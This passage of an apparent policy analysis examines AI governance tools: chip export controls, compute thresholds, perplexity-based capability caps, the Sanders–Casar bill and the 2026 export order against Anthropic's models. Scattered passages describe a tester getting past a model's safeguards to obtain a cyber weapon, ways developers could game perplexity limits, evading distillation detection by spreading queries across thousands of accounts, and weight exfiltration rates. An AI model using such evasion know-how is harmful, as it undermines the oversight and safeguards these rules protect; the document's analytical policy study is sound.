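Chinese developers get much of their computing power by getting around the controls, either by smuggling chips or by using them remotely. Grunewald estimates that these chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The alleged diversions reported by Epoch AI alone equal a quarter of what China legally imported or made itself. CNAS estimated a much lower share for smuggled chips, with a median of 10 percent of the training capacity China added in 2024 and a range of 1 to 40 percent. If Grunewald is right, stopping both smuggling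 and remote use could matter more than tightening the performance limits further, until Chinese factories make up the difference. Nobody has shown how many months this would delay Chinese developers, who have also learned to train good models with less computing power.

### How the controls rate

Selling chips and renting them out fail in different ways, so they need separate ratings.

| Failure mode | Selling chips | Renting computing power |
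|---|---|---|
| Definition failure | Partly repeats | Partly repeats |
| Verification gap | Partly repeats | Repeats |
| Industry opposition | Partly repeats | Avoids, so far |
| Coverage gap | Partly repeats | Partly repeats |

The performance limits that define controlled chips did not cover Nvidia's H800 and H20 at first, but regulators corrected each mistake within about 18 months, far faster than Wassenaar fixed its spyware entry. The threshold for rented computing is a clear number, but customers can split their orders to stay under it.

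Inspectors can look for chips and use power consumption and trade records as clues, but a long investigation has not settled what happened to Megaspeed's chips. When computing power is rented, inspectors mostly have to trust the operator's records of who the customer is and what it is doing. Checks on the work a chip performs might change this, but no regulator uses them yet.

Chip makers helped defeat the Diffusion Rule and won permission to sell stronger chips to China, but the restrictions on Nvidia's best chips remained. The remote-access rule took effect largely as drafted, at real cost to the chip makers, though the comment period could still lead to exemptions.

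American law applies to nearly all leading chips at the point of manufacture, which was never true of the encryption controls on software. Chinese buyers can still get smuggled chips at a higher price, or weaker ones from Huawei. According to Nanos and colleagues, they can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

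## Legal limits set by training compute or measured capability

The chip rules control who may buy or rent fast hardware. Other laws set a compute threshold and impose duties on any developer that uses more operations than that to train one model. Two proposals from autumn 2026, one from OpenAI and one from members of Congress, would instead limit how capable a model may become, however much compute is used to train it.

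### Working out the number

Developers usually estimate training compute from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Chips run below their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 35 percent utilisation, they together do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 6 × 10²³ a day. After 90 days they have done about 5.4 × 10²⁵.

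| Rule | Threshold | When the example passes it | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Day 17 | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Not within 90 days (day 166) | Report training plans and safety test results to the government |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Not within 90 days (day 166) | Publish safety information, report critical safety incidents |

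The European figure only creates a presumption that a model is risky. A developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the figure. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent. In the example, the true training compute could be anywhere from 3.8 to 7.1 × 10²⁵, which doesn't change the result under any of the three rules.

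DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen below all of these thresholds. At the same speed and utilisation, its 2.8 million chip-hours come to 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the European threshold.

### How the number ages

The computer-speed limits of the 1990s became outdated as hardware improved, but a compute threshold does so even if hardware stays the same, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

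Suppose a laboratory trains a model today with 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer will need only 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, operations to match that model in three years. The 20,000 chips in the example could perform them in about six days, and the new model would be well below every threshold in the table.

The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to 14 months. If the halving time were 14 months, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would still take 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations three years later, above the European threshold. If it were five months, that would take about 7 × 10²³.

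Their data stop in 2023, and the threefold estimate may now be too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model abilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That doesn't directly give a rate of algorithmic progress, because developers were also using more compute. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* describes a way to separate the two causes by comparing the trend in scores with the compute used for each model.

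How much it matters that a compute threshold ages depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to monitor the few companies at the front of the field, a fixed threshold works for years because those companies keep increasing their compute, though it will also start to cover companies well behind them. If lawmakers want to cover every model with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold fails once a smaller training run can produce that ability. The revoked US order partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

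The Commission can change the European threshold itself, through a procedure for updating the law. California's legislature has to pass a new statute.

### Abilities that don't come from more training compute

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the developer rewards good results. Developers can't avoid the thresholds just by moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU's counts fine-tuning. But a computing operation doesn't add the same ability in both stages.

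OpenAI's recent models show how far training compute and capability can diverge. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came only from work after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o scores 127 on a combined index of abilities and o3 scores 149. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* offers regulators some reassurance, because if reinforcement learning does use compute inefficiently, developers who push it much further will use enough compute in total for regulators to notice.

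No threshold counts the compute used to run a finished model, but a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies on one problem.

A small model can also be trained on a large model's answers. The EU's rules count the operations used to generate this training data, but that number is small. If a large model needs 10¹² operations to produce each word fragment (an illustrative figure), generating a trillion fragments takes 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The small model gets some of the benefit of the far larger number of operations used to train the large one. If another company runs the large model and sells its answers, the small model's developer may not know how many operations to count.

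The EU's 2025 guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes legally responsible as the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the example model, that is about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out how much compute the original used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model in the EU's high-risk class.

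The one-third compute threshold exempts the thousands of small businesses that adapt a model to their own paperwork. But removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the rule usually won't cover someone who does this to a downloadable model. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

### What the companies changed in the state laws

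California's first attempt, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic won amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a rule based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

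A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The objection to counting compute evidently mattered less once the duties were lighter. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the full set of duties.

Companies also helped to scale back SB 53. An analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes that the bill's sponsors made "to address opposition concerns" after the committee passed it 10–0. They raised the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department will instead send the legislature a yearly report with recommendations. Removing the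 Attorney General's power drew less attention than dropping the audits, but it is why California can't easily update an ageing threshold.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature's version covered developers based on their training spending and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation. The law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 has a $500 million revenue floor and a maximum first fine of $1 million, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical incident, against 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois, by contrast, signed a law in July 2026 that is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the companies that avoided audits in California will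 therefore face them in Illinois.

A revenue floor uses a figure that accountants already check, doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve, and exempts university laboratories and small firms. But revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for compliance and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing falls below the floor, and a foreign developer that gives its models away may too. In California such companies still have to report incidents, but they don't have to publish a safety framework.

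### Perplexity as a limit

OpenAI has since proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would bind its own most advanced work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. The proposed yardstick comes from the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had argued for it eight days earlier.

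That yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, their product is 0.01, the fourth root of that is about 0.32, and perplexity is one divided by that root, or about 3.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. "Pretraining loss", another common form of the measure, is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

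Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in prediction is the thing to track, because most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of text. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Laboratories would then agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

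Perplexity has one clear advantage over counting operations. A better algorithm lowers a model's perplexity without changing its compute total, so a perplexity limit doesn't become outdated in the same way as a compute limit. An employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), preferred perplexity to compute for that reason.

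The main defect of a perplexity limit is that it doesn't account for training after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) finds three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, one of which is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 for overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A perplexity limit set between their losses would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

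OpenAI's own figures support the same conclusion over a longer period. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that they show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A cap set at GPT-4's level would barely have restricted OpenAI's best products in that time. But pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap adopted now would be more restrictive than it would have been then.

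Kaplan also objects that developers could easily evade the limit by training in ways that worsen the loss figure without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, which makes its perplexity infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might not look like cheating, because a company can have honest reasons to change its training data or objective.

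Scores are hard to compare between companies even when everyone is honest, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of about one in a million (2⁻²⁰). If one model splits the passage into ten tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into eight longer tokens, its perplexity is 5.7, though it predicted the passage equally well. Scoring per character would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared test text. They regard comparison between companies as one of the smaller problems.

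Kaplan's third drawback is that if a rule caps only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce a model that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall ability after all training, skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to reduce to a number that rival companies would accept.

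Larsen and colleagues also warn that researchers would go on improving their algorithms under a cap without using the improvements, so anyone who broke the agreement, or stole from the companies in it, could quickly catch up with the old trend. They still think the proposal would do good, because some delay is better than none and companies could amend a first standard later. They would like an independent adjudicator, which Pachocki's essay doesn't name, and a limit on research into better pretraining algorithms.

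*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan as "a fancy" way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the measurement, since companies seldom publish such data, but fair about the commitment, since OpenAI has not published a number it promises to stay under. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), OpenAI executives have also led lobbying through Leading the Future, a political action committee that promotes AI policies the industry likes.

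### The "precursor" traits in the Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

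The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. It defines a "precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, inside a company or outside it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that these traits describe models already in use.

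The first capability on the list is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. A company could reasonably argue that no current model automates the process, because people still choose the questions and check the results. But a model also qualifies if it greatly accelerates the process. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. If doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating the process, which lawyers could dispute for years, the bill already covers those models.

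The trait of getting around restrictions to hack into computers leaves much less room for argument. The sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can do this and that they "can automate research to build smarter AI", and a prosecutor could quote both statements.

Even the bill's definition of superintelligence is broad. It includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, whereas most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released its Astra model, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, Astra could fall under the main ban as well as the list of precursors.

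The charge is correct, at least for the hacking trait and probably for research. Much of this looks deliberate, though Reason treats it as a drafting flaw. The sponsors wanted to halt advanced development. In their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as unauthorised cyberattacks, which makes sense only if some existing systems have them.

The stronger criticism is that the wording also covers people the bill isn't aimed at. Security firms use models that can break into computers to find weak spots before criminals do, so the bill repeats the problem of the 2013 spyware definition, which also covered defenders' tools. The word "possess" could apply to a hobbyist with a downloaded model on a home computer. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The phrase "could lead to" has no lower limit,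 since almost any improvement in a general model might contribute to a better one.

Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican support. It would avoid the hacking trait but would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the current bill uses once without defining.

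### Ratings for the two approaches

Here "capability limits" means both the perplexity proposal and the Sanders–Casar definitions.

| Failure mode | Compute thresholds | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|
| Definition failure | Partly repeats | Repeats |
| Verification gap | Partly repeats | Partly repeats |
| Industry opposition | Partly repeats | Too early to rate |
| Coverage gap | Partly repeats | Repeats |

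Compute thresholds miss capable small models, and they miss more of them every year. The EU can correct many of these errors by changing the threshold or designating a model below it. California can't, and its rule alone would come close to fully repeating the 2013 mistake. Among the capability limits, those based on perplexity miss much of what makes a model dangerous, while those based on precursor traits cover a lot of lawful work. A measure taken after all training, as Kaplan prefers, would probably work better than either, but no rule uses one yet.

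Developers add up their own compute, and an outsider can compare the total with the number of chips they own and the electricity they use. An outsider can easily reproduce a perplexity score if the developer grants access and hasn't tampered with the model. Testing for traits is harder. If a test doesn't find a trait, the testers may not have tried hard enough, and Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors may have to run some extra training to bring out abilities a company has hidden. Neither compute totals nor capability tests have had a real trial under a rule that someone wanted to break.

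The compute laws closely fit the middle rating for industry opposition. Companies helped to defeat SB 1047 and won narrower terms in SB 53, but the compute threshold and the duty to report survived. No capability limit is binding yet. OpenAI's support for a capability limit is weak evidence that companies would accept a binding one, because a company that proposes a voluntary limit chooses where to set it.

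Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem for capability limits because they work as caps. A developer outside California's law gains little by skipping the paperwork, and the EU's rules apply to any model on the European market, wherever its maker is based. If American laboratories stopped at an agreed level, a laboratory outside the agreement could catch up and then offer a stronger model than any of theirs.

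## Export controls on AI models and their weights

The compute laws impose obligations on developers who train large models. Governments have also tried to control finished models as exports, as they do machine tools and spyware consoles. The United States put model weights on its control list in January 2025 but dropped the rule before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it used a different export power to make Anthropic withdraw two models overnight, and in October China published its own draft control list.

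Whether an export control on an AI model can work depends on how the developer supplies the model. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Others keep the weights on their own servers, so customers never receive the model and instead send it questions through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

### The weights rule of January 2025

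The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its limits on chips, also contained the first US export control on AI models. The control covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting pretraining and all later training, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that officials feared better models would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

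Exporters would have needed a licence for every country. BIS would normally have approved exports to companies from 18 close partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refused the rest. Under an exception, American and partner companies could keep weights in most other countries without a licence if the storage site met set security standards.

The rule exempted open weights, because US export controls don't cover published technology. Restricting a closed model weaker than one anyone can download would be pointless, so BIS also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The threshold would have risen whenever someone published a larger model.

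Suppose the largest published model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, but one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would. A company could also download the published model and train it further in private. It would need a licence for the result only if the extra training used more than a quarter of the original compute, here 5 × 10²⁵ operations. (For smaller originals, the cutoff was never lower than 2.5 × 10²⁵.)

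Exempting closed models smaller than the largest published model was a better way to keep the limit current than the computer-speed controls of the 1990s, which officials raised by guessing what would soon be on sale. But it let foreign developers set the American threshold. If a Chinese company published a very large but badly trained model, every closed American model below that size would be exempt, including much better ones.

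### Objections and rescission

American technology companies warned that the whole rule would disrupt their business. ArentFox Schiff noted that classifying a closed model would take work, since a company would have to compare its training compute with that of the leading open model. BIS also expected cloud providers to ask customers from outside the partner countries who trained a model above the threshold whether they meant to export it.

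The rule also claimed authority over nearly all closed models trained abroad, because they were trained on chips subject to US controls. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn, doubted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that foreign developers would learn of this claim or submit to it. Gomes complains instead that the exemption for open weights left the rule covering only a narrow class of models.

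On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI diffusion rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

The stated reason for dropping the rule concerned the rule as a whole, and the loudest opposition was about chips, so the entry on model weights may have been dropped only because it was part of the same document. Nobody tested whether the entry would have worked. When the government wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had no list entry to use.

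### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to it because it was so good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Developers could then ask whether a model qualified for a government review of up to a month before its release.

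The order was voluntary and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security says the President could not lawfully have made the review mandatory without statutory authority.

A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, to the public. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

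Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the legal instrument as an "is informed" letter. BIS uses these letters to tell an individual company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. It had used them before to block chip sales to China. They take effect immediately, without public consultation.

Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners of every nationality. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

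The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness".

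Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block a model, but said they should do so through a transparent process set by statute, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

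### Is answering a question an export?

Rozenshtein explains that Commerce could have meant to control three different things. The weights are the easiest of these to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign staff.

The letter could also have been meant to cover the models' answers. US rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. A recipe or an answer to a tax question would not, yet the letter restricted the models as a whole.

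The third possibility is that the controls cover access to the model. BIS has long treated computing supplied over a network as a service outside its rules. According to Harvard Law Review, the regulations require a "release" of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release. A user who sends Fable a question sees none of its weights, design or source code.

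Commerce's best reply is that someone who asks enough questions can use the answers to train a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though an expert can, with much work, recover source code from it. The comparison is imperfect because training on another model's answers is routine and much easier than reconstructing source code. Even so, the risk comes from millions of questions, so it might justify limits on heavy users but is a weak reason to cut off a foreign nurse who asks ten a week.

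The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' output was protected information. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

### From export control to release approval

In late June Lutnick eased the order. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a letter that removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned on 1 July.

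By then the order had also changed how OpenAI released its models. On 26 June the company launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman said the government had asked for the limited launch instead of the open one the company had planned. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

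The think tank's inference is reasonable, though OpenAI might have agreed anyway. A company with government contracts has several reasons to cooperate, and the delay was only 12 days.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The chip rules, by contrast, have public thresholds that any engineer can check. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a simple screen, based on compute or ability, so developers know whether to expect a review.

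The June order did the most harm to people it wasn't aimed at. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, it hurt cyber defenders, who were using the models to protect networks. Security researchers had made the same objection to the 2015 spyware rule. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the order also set off a push abroad for AI that Washington can't switch off. If foreign customers move to other suppliers, the next such order will have less effect.

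### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, app or API. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse. Until the ministry finalizes the list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

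China has therefore made clear that an AI model's answer to a foreigner's question is not an export, a point that Commerce left open in June. This protects the overseas business of Chinese AI companies, but it also leaves foreign rivals free to train on the answers.

Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is also exempt. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. This may be the most important part of the draft, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The licensing would change little if officials approved every application, but if Beijing began to refuse some, it could slow the spread of open-weight models more than any American export rule could.

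### How a controlled model spreads anyway

In December 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at about three months in late 2025. An export control on closed weights therefore delays most users by months, unless the gap widens. Few people have the hardware to run the largest models at home, but others can rent a server.

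*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a developer can't take back a published model and that users can remove its safeguards with a little more training. Governments could require a licence before publication, but an article on Just Security objects that developers would then have to check every customer's identity, which would end open access, and that the rule would do little about domestic misuse. Another argues that restricting American open models would push users towards Chinese ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious are the chips and data centres that run the models.

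A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a thief could send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. If the developer limited unexplained outgoing traffic to ten gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days and the developer would have a much better chance of noticing it. Export licensing doesn't help against thieves, who ignore the requirement. The security standards in the 2025 rule might have helped, but they applied to copies held abroad, and American companies keep many of their weights in the United States.

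A rival can gain some of a model's skills without its weights by training on the model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

Training a copy of a model on its answers is hard to stop, as a hypothetical example shows. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 20 billion tokens and cost $500,000 at $25 per million. If the buyer spread the questions over 5,000 accounts and 50 days, each account would ask 40 a day, as a busy customer might. A nationality check would catch only buyers who gave their real nationality. The provider's best chance is to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of customers asking systematically varied versions of the same question.

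In 2026 some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying. The industry campaigned against the idea, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* in Tech Policy Press. A ban inside the United States would not remove any copied skills from models that people elsewhere had already downloaded.

**Foreign staff.** Showing the weights to a foreign colleague in San Francisco counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". The 2025 rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or its partners, but not temporary staff. The June 2026 letter had no such exemption. Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out researchers needed to fix the weakness, and that a lasting ban would drive away foreign talent. Commerce reversed this part of the letter first. Even a strict rule would not stop staff from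 taking their knowledge of how to train a model to another employer.

### Are published weights speech?

The encryption cases of the 1990s support free-speech protection less strongly for model weights than for source code, because people read source code. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and a developer who publishes them gives the public information. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is an open question whether the First Amendment protects weights, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

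His advice is prudent because the court in Bernstein's case objected most to the almost unlimited discretion that the licensing system gave officials, and the secret framework of 2026 has the same defect. The constitutional risk is greater for a rule that stops people from publishing weights than for one that stops a company from sending a closed file to a single foreign buyer, which is more like an ordinary sale.

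Publishers could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which a US agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic or political importance. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### Controlling the file, the access or the release

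The 2025 rule controlled model weights, the June order controlled access to models, and the voluntary framework covers their release. China's draft mostly controls weights, because it covers deployment abroad but not remote use.

| Failure mode | File | Access | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition failure | Partly repeats | Repeats | Partly repeats |
| Verification gap | Repeats | Partly repeats | Avoids, for hosted models |
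| Industry opposition | Repeats | Partly repeats | Avoids, so far |
| Coverage gap | Partly repeats | Repeats | Partly repeats |

A weights file is easy to define, and the 2025 compute threshold could be adjusted, but compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. The June letter specified exactly which two models it covered, but it cut off all lawful users along with any attackers. The release framework's criteria are secret, although a developer can at least ask whether its model qualifies. Critics had a similar complaint about BIS's 2015 draft, which never stated its aim.

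Nobody can prove that a stolen weights file has not been copied. Access to a hosted model is easier to check because the provider logs every request, although it may not know who is making it. A public release is visible immediately, which is soon enough for a hosted model, since the developer can switch it off, but too late for open weights. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The June order qualifies that claim, since Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the models were offline within hours, faster than inspectors have ever stopped the use of a chemical or a computer.

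The government withdrew the weights rule, though mainly because of its other parts. Anthropic could not prevent the June order but won narrower terms within about two weeks. Developers have gone along with the release framework, which has so far been a small burden. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other American models with similar hacking capabilities, so a determined attacker could have switched to one of them. Controls on files and releases also leave somewhat weaker open-weight models available.

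CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes officials as trying to avoid controlling either too little or too much. With the largest closed models, officials have an advantage they lacked with spyware, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead the field and are easy to contact. These companies have lawyers, security teams and logs. They also want to keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, while the researchers who fought the 2015 rule depended on sharing what they found. A licence for moving closed weights would therefore meet less resistance than the spyware rule did, and the companies would be doing most of the work of protecting the weights anyway.

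The advantage of having few developers doesn't extend to the people who use the models or adapt open ones. They are as scattered as security researchers were in 2015, and many of them are security researchers. The small number of developers also makes it easier for a government to favour one and punish another. When Commerce acted against Anthropic, the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would protect developers from such pressure and let outsiders judge whether the next order is about safety.

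## Verifying an international limit on AI training

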